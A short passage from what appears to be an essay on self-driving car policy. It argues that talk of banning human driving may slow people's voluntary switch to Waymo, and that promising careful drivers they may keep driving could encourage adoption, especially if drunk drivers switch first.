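Talk of a mandate could also slow voluntary switching. An article in The Argument reports that some people resist Waymo because they fear the law will go straight from permitting self-driving cars to requiring them. If that fear is common, promising careful drivers that they may keep driving could get more people into self-driving cars than threatening to ban them from driving. Such a promise would lead to few additional deaths in its early years if drunk drivers were the first to switch.
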